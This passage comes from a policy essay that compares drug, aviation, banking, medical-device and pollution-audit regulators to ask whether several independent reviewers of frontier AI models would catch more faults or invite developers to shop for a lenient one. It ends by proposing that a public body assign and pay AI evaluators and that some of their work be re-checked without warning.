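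The FDA also benefited from being late. The warning about nerve damage came from patients in countries that had already allowed the drug, and nobody would have had that warning if every country had waited. Different decisions in different countries can also help to identify a cause. A German researcher, H. Weicker, asked American hospitals whether they had seen more of these deformities, and only one, in Cincinnati, had. He wrongly believed that thalidomide was on sale in the United States, so he took this as evidence that the drug was not the cause. If he had known that the FDA had kept it off the market, the same replies would have been evidence against the drug.

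The thalidomide case shows that a second agency can prevent a disaster, but not how often this happens. People remember it because the refusal to approve the drug turned out to be right, and they seldom remember the good drugs that similar refusals delayed.

### How often American and European agencies disagree

Comparing decisions on every application that two agencies have both decided is more informative. Kashoki, Hanaizi and colleagues (2019), in *A comparison of EMA and FDA decisions for new drug marketing applications*, did this for 107 applications decided between 2014 and 2016 by the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which advises the European Commission on whether to approve drugs. The agencies agreed on 91 percent of initial decisions and 98 percent of final ones.

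*EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval* (Brennan, 2019) reports eight drugs that the EMA approved but the FDA at first did not, and one that the FDA approved but the EMA at first did not. The agencies ultimately remained divided over only two, a fertility treatment and the muscular dystrophy drug ataluren, both of which Europe had approved. In 2025 the European Commission declined to renew ataluren's authorisation because later studies had not confirmed that it worked, so the FDA's caution on that drug looks justified.

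The agencies mostly differed over whether a drug worked rather than whether it was dangerous. Sometimes they had read the same data differently, and sometimes the company had given them different data. Most of the FDA's later approvals came after it asked for and received information that the EMA had already seen during its first review, so in those cases the FDA had not found a fault that the EMA missed.

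An agreement rate of 91 percent is also less impressive than it sounds, because companies rarely apply before they have a good case, so most applications are likely to be approved. Two agencies that each approved 95 percent of applications at random would agree about 90 percent of the time.

The FDA and EMA agree much less when more of the applications are doubtful. Both run schemes that give extra support to promising drugs still in development, and companies apply on early evidence. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that companies sent 151 requests to both schemes between 2016 and 2020, and that the agencies reached the same answer on 93 of them, or 62 percent. Across both agencies, 47 percent of the answers were yes, so chance alone would have produced agreement on about half the requests. When the agencies disagreed, it was usually because they interpreted the same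 data differently. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* looked at 21 uses of cancer drugs that at least one agency had approved on limited evidence. The EMA withheld approval from four and the FDA from one.

Evidence about the dangers of a frontier model probably resembles these early data more than a finished drug application. If so, two AI gatekeepers would disagree more often than the headline figure for drugs suggests. Only some of that disagreement would be useful, because both gatekeepers would sometimes be guessing.

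Companies also decide which agencies review a drug. Ding, Hopkins and Martin (2026), in *Discordance in orphan drug approvals between the U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, examined 814 FDA approvals of treatments for rare diseases from 2011 to 2023. By the end of 2023, a third of them had no European authorisation, but the EMA had refused only nine. Ding and colleagues conclude that in most of the other cases the company never applied, perhaps because it did not expect to earn enough in Europe. An AI developer could likewise keep a model out of a country with a strict reviewer, and that reviewer would then never examine it.

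### Reading the same trials

When two agencies agree, both may be right, or both may have relied on the same flawed trial, since drug regulators rarely run trials of their own.

*FDA first to global follow-on* (Kim, Urushihara and colleagues, 2026) measured how much evidence the agencies share. It covered 36 cancer treatments that the FDA had been the first to approve, under a fast-track scheme, between 2019 and 2023, and 61 later approvals of the same treatments in Europe, Australia and Japan. In 51 of the 61, the later agency relied on the same main trials as the FDA. Most of these trials had no comparison group, and nearly all of those behind the FDA's approvals had fewer than 200 patients. When four agencies rely on the same trial of 200 patients, they will all miss any side effect too rare to appear in it.

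Many regulators made the same error with the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx. It was on sale in more than 80 countries when its maker withdrew it in 2004, after a longer trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Additional regulators would probably not have established this from the original trials.

Later reviewers sometimes see more evidence. When the EMA used the same trial as the FDA, it usually had more recent results, typically by about six months. Japan often looked separately at Japanese patients, and a few of its approvals involved additional trials for Japan. For cell and gene therapies, companies tend to report the same trials to the FDA and the EMA but often submit different evidence from them, according to Craven (2025), in *Study*. This makes the two reviews less alike, though the company, rather than the regulator, may be choosing which evidence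 differs.

The agencies have also worked to become more similar. The EMA describes joint working groups on cancer drugs, statistics and inspections, and joint advice to companies before their trials begin. It suggests that this cooperation may explain some of the agreement. Officials of the two agencies wrote the comparison of the 107 applications, and they treated the high rate of agreement as good news. It probably is for patients waiting for a drug, but if the two agencies have come to ask the same questions, the second one gives patients less extra protection.

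### Two Alzheimer's drugs

Aducanumab and lecanemab are antibodies that clear a protein called amyloid from the brain. The FDA and the EMA disagreed about both drugs, but the second review was more useful for lecanemab.

The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 because the drug removed amyloid, and the agency considered this reasonably likely to help patients. The EMA refused it that December. The EMA's *Refusal of the marketing authorisation for Aduhelm (aducanumab)* describes conflicting results from two main studies with over 3,000 patients. The EMA did not accept that removing amyloid had been shown to improve symptoms. It reported that the manufacturer, Biogen, appealed but withdrew its application in 2022, after the EMA's committee indicated that the data would not be enough. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024.

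Both agencies knew that the two studies conflicted. They disagreed about how much proof to require from a company, so the second review produced a different decision but no new finding. American patients could also still take the drug despite Europe's refusal.

The FDA gave lecanemab full approval in July 2023, with the unanimous support of its outside advisers (Alzheimer Europe, 2024). A year later the EMA (2024) recommended refusing it. In a trial of 1,795 people, patients on lecanemab worsened by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale over 18 months, compared with 1.66 for those on a placebo. The EMA considered this benefit too small to justify the risk of swelling and bleeding in the brain, which was greatest in people with two copies of the ApoE4 gene.

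The company then proposed to exclude those people. The EMA (2024) looked at the same trial again without them and found brain swelling in 8.9 percent of treated patients, compared with 12.6 percent before, while the benefit stayed about the same. In November it recommended approval for everyone else, on condition that patients had brain scans before treatment and before three of the later doses. The European Commission approved lecanemab for this narrower group in 2025, according to pharmaphorum's *After delay, Alzheimer's drug Leqembi gets green light in EU*.

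The FDA also knew about the gene, but responded with a prominent warning on the label. Europe's second review therefore produced stricter conditions from the same evidence, but with a delay of nearly two years after the American approval. By the EMA's later standard, its first refusal wrongly blocked the drug for people with one copy of the gene or none, although it changed its recommendation within four months.

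The EMA also first refused Kisunla, another Alzheimer's antibody, and then accepted it for a restricted group in 2025. The same year it recommended refusing Elevidys, a gene therapy for muscular dystrophy that the FDA had approved, because the main trial had not shown that it improved patients' movement.

### The FDA's outside advisers

The FDA can also get a second opinion within the United States by asking a committee of outside experts to vote on a drug in public before it makes its own decision. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, collected the records of all 409 meetings of these committees from 2010 to 2021. In 88 percent of the votes they could compare with an FDA decision, the agency eventually did what the committee had recommended.

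Whether the FDA is more lenient or stricter than its advisers depends on when one counts. The table covers votes on new drugs.

| | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee in favour, FDA approved | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Committee against, FDA had not approved | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

After a year, the FDA had held back 22 drugs that the committee supported and approved eight that it opposed. By November 2022, the FDA had approved 20 of the 60 drugs that the committee opposed and was holding back only five that the committee supported. Those 20 approvals don't necessarily mean the FDA overruled the experts, because the median drug approved after a negative vote waited 700 days, long enough for the company to produce new evidence. The FDA seldom called the committee back to review that evidence.

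The 88 percent figure is also hard to interpret because, as Daval and colleagues suggest, the committees may persuade the FDA, they may predict what it was going to do anyway, or the FDA may set up the meetings to get the answer it wants. The FDA decides which drugs go to a committee, and it has been sending fewer. It held 50 committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. Another study that Daval and colleagues cite found that committees had reviewed over half of the new drugs approved in 2010 but only 6 percent of those approved in 2021.

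The committee on aducanumab voted almost unanimously against approval, and the FDA approved the drug anyway. The American system therefore included a reviewer that reached the same conclusion as the EMA, but that reviewer had no veto. Because the vote was public, the decision damaged the FDA's reputation. An AI testing institute that reported to a gatekeeper would be in much the same position as these committees. If the gatekeeper could choose which models to send it, the institute could lose its influence without being overruled.

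### How many countries reviewed the 737 MAX?

An airliner needs a type certificate, which confirms that its design meets the safety rules. The authority in the manufacturer's home country does the main review, and other authorities then "validate" its certificate. Under agreements with the home authority, they concentrate on new features and on points where their own rules differ, and accept most of its other findings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX 8 in March 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validated the certificate within weeks.

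Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down by moving part of the tail. A MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reports that investigators suspected MCAS had reacted to a single faulty sensor in each crash. The FAA (2021) later listed the aircraft's safety issues, and the first two were that MCAS used a single sensor and could repeat its commands.

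After the second crash, the FAA invited experts from NASA and nine foreign authorities to join its own staff in examining how it had certified the flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports their findings. The FAA had authorised a unit of Boeing employees to approve much of the work on its behalf, a practice called delegation that most aviation authorities use. It delegated about 40 percent of the certification plans at first and more later. It also delegated the safety documents on MCAS, which it had originally kept for itself. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that supervised it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers.

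The review team thought delegation could be safe if the FAA understood what it was delegating, but with MCAS it did not. Boeing had designed the system for sharp turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds during flight testing. The team found no documented safety analysis of the software after that change. The description of MCAS was spread over several documents, and the FAA's engineers could not have learned from the ones Boeing submitted which sensors the system used or how far it could move the tail. Boeing had also concluded several mistaken activations would be no worse than one, because it assumed the pilots would correct each in turn.

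The team believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. A foreign authority reading the same files could hardly have done better. When EASA validated the aircraft, it also recommended that Boeing submit an analysis of how single and multiple failures would affect the aircraft as a whole, but Boeing kept this as an internal document. Even if Boeing had submitted it, the analysis would have described an earlier and milder MCAS, because Boeing had not updated it for the low-speed version.

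### The groundings and the second reviews

The Ethiopian crash was on 10 March 2019. China and Indonesia grounded the MAX the next day. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU followed on 12 March, while the FAA said it had found no basis for doing so. Canada grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after its experts compared satellite tracking data from the two flights, and the United States acted later that day.

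The first countries to ground the MAX probably knew less about it than the FAA did. They had seen two new aircraft of the same type crash within five months and decided not to wait for an explanation. Their decision is better evidence for having several gatekeepers than anything that happened before the crashes. Even without doing its own tests, a separate authority may demand less proof of danger before it acts, particularly if its reputation does not depend on the original approval. But the groundings came after 346 people had died, and each authority could ground the MAX only in its own airspace.

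EASA then refused to rely on the FAA's approval of Boeing's repairs. EASA and Transport Canada, the Canadian regulator, each did their own review. They examined the rest of the flight controls as well as MCAS, and how pilots would cope with several alarms at once. Their own pilots flew the modified aircraft in 2020. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* had called the joint review a blow to the FAA's long-standing primacy, and these separate reviews were one result.

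The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020. The main changes it required made MCAS compare two sensors and stopped it from activating repeatedly. Canada and the EU waited until January 2021 and added some requirements. Both allowed pilots to switch off a false stall warning, which shakes the control column and can distract them in an emergency. EASA also temporarily banned using the autopilot for certain high-precision landings, and Boeing agreed to work on a further safeguard against faulty sensors.

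These additions are modest compared with the FAA's own changes, as one would expect after such a closely watched certification. But separate reviewers still found more to correct in an aircraft that the FAA had just spent 20 months re-examining, and the extra delay was only about two months.

### Signatures and reviews

In 2017 the Boeing 737 MAX had approvals from many countries but had been through roughly one full review, part of which Boeing did itself. By early 2021 at least three authorities had examined the flight controls in depth. An official list of approvals would not have shown this difference, so anyone counting AI reviewers should check what each one did.

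| What the second body does | Example | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the first body's findings | Most of the MAX's validation before 2019 | Very little that the first body missed |
| Judges the same evidence | EMA on aducanumab | A conclusion that the evidence doesn't support |
| Reanalyses the evidence or demands more | EMA on lecanemab, FDA on thalidomide | A group at higher risk, or a question the company never studied |
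| Runs its own tests | EASA and Transport Canada in 2020 | A fault that the company's documents don't mention |

The last of these matters most when the company doesn't know about a fault or hasn't reported it. It is also the most expensive, which is why drug regulators seldom do it. A large drug trial takes years and involves thousands of patients. An AI developer can give a second institute access to the same model on the same day, so two AI institutes could produce separate evidence far more cheaply than two drug agencies could, provided they didn't run the same tests.

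### The case for reliance

Repeating every review would still waste a lot of expert time. The FAA had about two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, and smaller countries have fewer experts. If these countries each certified every new airliner from scratch, they would either do it badly or keep safe aircraft on the ground for years. A small authority that relies on the FAA for routine matters can concentrate on a few serious questions.

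When drug agencies rely on each other's work, treatments can also reach patients sooner. The FDA started Project Orbis in 2019 with the Australian and Canadian regulators, and others have joined since. A company submits a cancer drug to several countries at about the same time. The agencies share and discuss their assessments, but each makes its own decision. In the first case, in September 2019, all three countries approved a drug combination for womb cancer on the same day.

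Accepting another agency's work doesn't always save time, though. Kim and colleagues found five cancer drugs for which Australia's approval matched the FDA's in every respect they measured, which is consistent with Australia relying directly on the FDA's review. The median Australian review of these drugs took 394 days, compared with 382 for other drugs in the study, although five cases are too few to prove much. The larger delay came before the review began, because companies typically applied in Australia about a year after applying in the United States. Project Orbis addresses that delay by getting companies to apply to several agencies at once, and each agency can still do its own review.

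Reliance failed in the case of the MAX, but banning reliance would be an overreaction. The harder problem is deciding which parts of a product need a second look. The joint review noted that some authorities already have guidelines for this, based on how critical a feature is, how new it is and what past experience suggests. The team thought MCAS should have stood out by those criteria. But Boeing's engineers had not considered it new, partly because an earlier version was already flying on a military tanker.

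A regulator that relies on other regulators' reviews therefore shouldn't let the company decide what is new. The EU's AI Office has a small safety team, so it could sensibly accept American results on a model's familiar abilities and test only a few things itself. But it would have to choose those tests without the developer's help, and include some abilities that the developer had described as unchanged.

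## Whether choosing one's reviewer lowers standards

A drug company can decide which countries to apply in, but it can't choose who reviews the drug in each one. In some other industries a firm can choose its reviewer, and critics of letting reviewers compete expect firms to pick the most lenient one. There is good evidence on this from American banks, bond ratings, car emissions tests and Indian pollution audits.

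### Why a reviewer might go easy

A reviewer funded by fees loses income when a client leaves. Public agencies can have the same problem, because their budget, staff and influence often depend on how many firms they oversee. A client can put pressure on its reviewer without making a threat, as long as the reviewer knows the client could leave.

Suppose an auditor has two AI developers as clients, each paying $10 million a year, and finds a serious fault in one developer's model. If the auditor reports the fault, there is a 50 percent chance that the developer will hire another auditor, so reporting costs $5 million a year on average. If the auditor keeps quiet, there is a 10 percent chance that the government will find out and revoke its licence. It would then lose both clients, so silence costs $2 million a year on average. An auditor that cared only about money would report the fault only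 if the chance of being caught were above 25 percent. If the developer couldn't switch auditors, the same auditor would report the fault even if the chance of being caught were very small.

Most auditors care about other things too, including their reputation and the truth. The example also assumes that one auditor's approval is enough.

### How American banks choose a supervisor

An American bank needs a charter, which is a licence to operate, and its charter determines who supervises it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency, supervises banks with a national charter. The state's banking department supervises a bank with a state charter, along with the Federal Reserve if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System, or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) if it has not. Until 2011, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised savings institutions,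 or thrifts, that held a separate federal charter.

A bank can switch supervisors without the current one's permission, although the new one has to accept it. Rezende (2014), in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, explains that the OCC and most state departments charge the banks they supervise, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC do not. Rosen (2005), in *Switching primary federal regulators*, reports that the OCC lost fees worth 2 percent of its budget when Chase Manhattan chose a state charter in 1995. When Chase's successor returned to a national charter in 2004, New York's banking department lost 27 percent of its revenue.

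Banks also have harmless reasons to switch, so switching alone does not show that choice lowers standards. State charters are usually cheaper, and a law professor quoted by the Richmond Fed says that a state regulator is more likely than the OCC to answer a small bank's phone call.

### The same banks under two sets of examiners

Comparing supervisors is difficult because they oversee different banks. A supervisor that gives better ratings may be lenient or may have attracted safer banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by using a rotation set by a 1994 law. Federal and state examiners take turns at most state-chartered banks, alternating every 12 months, or every 18 months at smaller banks, and the schedule doesn't depend on how the bank is doing.

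Each examination ends with a rating from 1 (no serious concern) to 5 (urgent concern). The rating affects what a bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it may merge or open branches. Agarwal and colleagues compared the ratings that federal and state examiners gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010. Only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination took part in the rotation, so most were healthy.

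| Changes in a bank's rating | By federal examiners | By state examiners |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3, 4 or 5 | 69% | 31% |
| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |

Both sets of examiners applied the same rules. The difference was largest for management quality, where examiners have the most discretion. When it was the federal examiners' turn, banks also reported more bad loans, lower profits and more capital. Their lending did not grow more slowly, so the stricter examiners do not seem to have restricted credit, at least in the short run.

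Agarwal and colleagues also found signs that the leniency did harm. The gap between federal and state ratings was wider in states where more banks failed. A bank whose gap was one standard deviation wider was 40 percent more likely to end up in severe trouble. These correlations don't prove that state leniency caused the failures. But if federal examiners were just too harsh, we wouldn't expect the banks they worried about to do worse later.

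The study gives less support to the theory that fees cause leniency. State examiners were more lenient towards larger banks, which pay larger fees, but these banks also employ more people and are harder to understand. The local economy had the strongest influence. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap between the two sets of examiners was about 50 percent wider. States that spent more of their budget on training were less lenient. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that examiners were lenient towards banks in the hope of a job there.

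The rotation also meant that no bank in the study could choose its next examiner. The results therefore show how much a bank could gain by choosing its supervisor, but not what happens when it does so. Banks may respond to the difference, since more new banks opened in, or moved to, the states with the most lenient examiners.

The rotation itself reduced scrutiny. Before it began, federal and state examiners both oversaw these banks all the time. Afterwards, the banks received better ratings and reported fewer bad loans than similar banks and thrifts outside the rotation. The change reduced paperwork, as Congress intended, but a bank now faced its stricter examiner only half as often. An AI law that let federal and state reviewers alternate could have the same effect, even if developers couldn't choose their reviewer.

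### Countrywide and the Office of Thrift Supervision

Countrywide was one of the largest mortgage lenders in the United States. On 12 March 2007 it gave up its national bank charter and became a thrift, with the OTS's approval, according to the OCC. The company said it was switching for the efficiency of having a single primary regulator, National Mortgage News reported in *Countrywide Plans Thrift Conversion*. *Countrywide Thrift Conversion OK'd*, from the same publication, quoted its chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, as saying that the change "aligns the regulatory supervision of the company with our strategic objectives".

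The official inquiry into the financial crisis gave a less flattering explanation. As Agarwal and colleagues summarise it, the OCC had been looking more closely at Countrywide's property appraisals, and the Federal Reserve had criticised mortgages that let borrowers choose how much to pay each month. The trade publication HousingWire passed on a report at the time that the OTS would also require smaller capital reserves.

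The move can't explain most of Countrywide's bad loans, because the company had made many of them while the OCC was still its supervisor. House prices were already falling when it moved, and Bank of America bought it the following year. The case is better evidence of why a firm switches supervisors than of how much harm switching does.

Washington Mutual, the largest thrift, is a clearer example of how the OTS supervised its clients. According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a report by a US Senate subcommittee, the OTS funded itself through fees from the firms it regulated, and Washington Mutual paid up to 15 percent of those fees. Between 2004 and 2008, OTS examiners identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank and its subprime lender, Long Beach. The bank promised to correct them but didn't, and the OTS took no enforcement action until the bank was losing billions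 of dollars. At times the OTS also obstructed the FDIC's own examinations. Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008, the largest bank failure in American history.

So the examiners were competent enough to find the problems, but the agency failed to act on them. An AI reviewer could fail in the same way, by producing a thorough technical report and then ignoring it when making its decision. The Center for Responsible Lending, an advocacy group, argued in 2009 that both the OTS and the OCC had come to see banks as customers whose fees they feared losing.

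Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and most of its work passed to the OCC the next year. Many small banks then reportedly moved from federal to state charters, so closing one agency didn't stop banks from seeking a regulator they preferred.

### Rosen's reply

Rosen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, doubts that competition between bank regulators is mainly harmful. A single regulator that fears blame for failures has little reason to allow anything new. *Is Three a Crowd* (Rosen 2003) found evidence that banks switch regulators partly to get away from examiners who want a "quiet life" with little effort. Regulators also seemed to specialise, so a bank with a new strategy could move to one that suited it.

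Rosen's later article covers 2,298 cases of banks switching regulators between 1977 and 2003. The main analysis leaves out the roughly one third that followed mergers, because a merger affects a bank's results in many other ways. After switching, banks' returns stayed the same or rose, and banks did not fail more often. If regulators were competing to be lenient, banks should have taken more risk after switching, and more of them should have failed. The improvement in returns came from switches made after 1991, and earlier switches made little difference.

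Rezende's findings are more worrying, because they suggest that a bank's rating improves when it changes supervisor. Among national banks with a mediocre rating of 3, about two thirds of those that switched to a state charter were upgraded at the next examination, compared with about a third of those that stayed. Among state banks, half of those that switched were upgraded, compared with a third of those that stayed. Supervisors might accept only the more promising applicants, so Rezende isolated the effect of switching by using differences in fees, which push some banks to switch for reasons unrelated to their health. The effect remained, and switching raised a bank's chance of being considered sound to almost 100 percent. Among banks with the same rating, those that had switched were also more likely to fail.

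Colonial Bank changed supervisors in 1997, 2003 and 2008. The OCC, which supervised it before the last change, was preparing to downgrade it and believed the bank left for that reason. The bank failed in 2009.

Rosen and Rezende may both be right. Rosen's results suggest that switching supervisors doesn't make the average bank more dangerous, while Rezende's suggest that a good rating from a new supervisor means less than the same rating from the old one. Rezende's result matters more for AI, because a government or a customer would rely on the approval without being able to check the model. Rosen's data also end in 2003, before the financial crisis exposed many of the risks that banks had taken.

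American regulators have since made it harder to escape a bad review. Under guidance from 2009, a bank's rating should stay in force when it switches supervisors, and the new supervisor should turn away a bank that faces serious enforcement action. Dodd-Frank added further conditions. Banks in good standing can still move freely, according to the Mercatus Center's *Consolidating Bank Supervisors*. This seems a sensible compromise, because banks can still escape a lazy examiner, as Rosen describes, but have much less to gain by leaving a strict one.

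### Breast implants

Before a manufacturer can sell a high-risk medical device in the EU, it needs a certificate from a "notified body". These are mostly private firms that national governments have approved. The manufacturer chooses one and pays it, and the certificate is valid throughout the EU.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved kind. At least 300,000 women worldwide received its implants. The German firm TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and never inspected the implants themselves or the business records. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

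PIP deceived its certifier, and there is no good evidence that it chose TÜV Rheinland for being lenient. A 2012 test is more direct evidence on whether manufacturers can shop for a lenient certifier. Reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a manufacturer and asked certifiers in several countries about a hip implant whose paperwork described a design much like one that had been withdrawn for harming patients. Some certifiers were still willing to take it on, and a manufacturer needs only one certifier.

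The EU responded in 2013 with unannounced inspections and stricter checks on the certifiers. Under a further regulation that took effect in 2021, a manufacturer can still choose its certifier, but it can't apply to two at once for the same assessment, and it must disclose earlier refusals and withdrawn applications. This stops it from quietly trying one certifier after another until one agrees. The stricter rules also left too few certifiers, and in 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines for older devices to 2027 and 2028 to avoid device shortages. An AI law could easily run into the same problem, given how few competent evaluators there are.

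### Bond ratings and car exhausts

Companies that issue bonds usually pay an agency to rate them. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the business, and then a third agency, Fitch, grew rapidly. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared industries and years in which Fitch's market share was larger or smaller. Where its share was larger, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings were worse at predicting which companies would default.

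Bae, Kang and Wang disputed this result in 2015, finding no clear effect once they allowed for lasting differences between industries. Fitch may have grown fastest where ratings were already high. The evidence about who pays is somewhat more direct. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed most where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

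Car emissions tests involve many more reviewers. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 testing facilities, mostly garages, in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a considerably higher share of cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. The state limited what garages could charge, so they could not easily compete on price, and some apparently offered drivers an easier test instead.

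This is a problem for Hadfield and Clark's plan, under which private regulators would compete for customers on cost and efficiency. Those customers also want to pass, and a regulator can offer them an easier pass without spending anything.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory chooses and pays an auditor, who visits three times, measures the pollution in the factory's air and water, and reports to the factory and the state regulator.

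The system had formal safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could work for the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while taking the required samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator considered the reports useless and hardly read them.

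Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to try something else. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants, and assigned about half at random to a new system for two years. The rest continued as before. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
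3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings, typically within about ten days.
4. In the second year, accuracy affected pay. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also re-checked some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that only 7 percent of these factories exceeded the legal limit for fine particles from boilers, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. Auditors had reported 73 percent of the factories as just below the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, but the colleges found only 19 percent in that range. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that the factory complied.

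Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the factories that couldn't choose them, so selecting better auditors can't explain the result. Some false reporting continued, though. Auditors reported 39 percent of the factories as just below the particle limit, while re-checks found 14 percent there.

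Pollution was also lower at the factories under the new system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations six months after the last audit. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is because honest reports changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them. It ordered or threatened closure in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases just above the limit.

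The experiment introduced all four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that this part mattered. Duflo and colleagues think the other parts would be weak alone. An auditor could keep the higher fee and still take a bribe if nobody re-checked the work, and a reputation for leniency would still attract clients if factories chose their own auditors. They estimate very tentatively that the new system cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300. They also warn that the people doing the re-checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

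### Who picks and pays AI evaluators

AI evaluation today has few of the features that worked in Gujarat.

| Arrangement | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | Who grants access | Who can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, new system | Researchers, at random | Central pool | The factory, by law | Report goes to the regulator |
| METR, by invitation | Developer | Mostly donors | Developer | METR, within agreed terms |
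| CAISI and AISI | Developer can decline | Taxpayers | Developer | The institute, within agreed terms |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Developer | Developer | Developer, which must have an audit | Developer publishes a summary; the state gets a redacted report |
| EU AI Office evaluation | European Commission | Mostly taxpayers | Developer, by law | Commission, within confidentiality rules |

The Illinois audits look most like Gujarat's old system. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor can still expect a satisfied developer to hire it again, and the state has no programme of re-checks. The verifiers in the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have had the same weakness, because developers would have chosen them.

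An evaluator that charges no fee can still depend on developers for access, which has much the same effect as a fee. METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although they give it free use of their models. It still needs them to invite it back, and a developer that disliked one report could offer less time or access for the next. The same is true of the government institutes as long as developers can decline to be evaluated.

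A developer can also limit what an evaluator publishes. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, and said that its other reports had not required such approval. There is no sign that OpenAI removed anything important. But readers of an evaluation usually can't tell what a developer asked the evaluator to leave out, and METR deserves credit for disclosing the condition.

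The Gujarat system would need some changes to work for frontier AI. An AI auditor has to learn how a company works, so assigning a new one every year would waste a lot of effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. Random assignment would also have to take conflicts of interest into account, because there are only about five frontier labs and few qualified auditors.

Re-checks are the harder part to apply to AI, because two honest evaluators can get very different results from the same model if one is better at drawing out its abilities. In Gujarat, everybody measured the same pollutants in the same way, so a large difference between two readings suggested that somebody had cheated or been careless. If a government paid AI auditors for matching its own results, they would learn to copy its tests, and evaluations would become too alike. The government would do better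 to re-check whether auditors really ran the tests they reported, and to pay a bonus for finding serious faults that others missed. The developer would also have to keep an exact copy of the model the auditor tested.

### Shopping among Europe's AI test schemes

The EU's AI Act also gives companies an opportunity to choose their reviewer. It requires member states to set up "regulatory sandboxes", where a company can test an AI system under a national authority's supervision before selling it. The sandboxes are mainly for "high-risk" systems, such as software that filters job applicants, rather than frontier models. Ahern (2025) warns in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that countries may interpret the Act differently and that companies could then engage in "sandbox arbitrage", choosing the country whose interpretation suits them best.

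A helpful sandbox could attract AI companies, so the countries have a motive for leniency even without fees. The danger is limited because joining is voluntary, the authority can't relax the law during the test, and taking part doesn't create a presumption that the product complies. Ahern thinks companies may find the sandboxes unattractive for these reasons. But a company that follows its sandbox's guidance in good faith is protected from fines under the Act, so a lenient interpretation could still be valuable. Ahern wants the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, to issue common rules instead of moving everything into one central sandbox.

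### When choice does harm, and how to prevent it

Having several reviewers lowers standards when the developer chooses among them, one approval is enough, and the reviewer gains by keeping the developer as a client. The harm is greatest when nobody repeats the reviewer's tests. If any of the first three conditions is missing, the developer has much less to gain from shopping for a lenient reviewer. For example, federal bank examiners who rotated with lenient state examiners stayed strict, because the banks couldn't avoid the federal exams.

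The most effective rule would bar developers from choosing their own reviewers. A public body would assign each developer a reviewer for several years and pay the reviewer from a levy on all developers. The reviewer would report directly to the government, and another body would re-check some of its work without warning. Several private reviewers could still develop different methods, which is the main advantage of a market for reviewers, but they would not compete for developers' favour.

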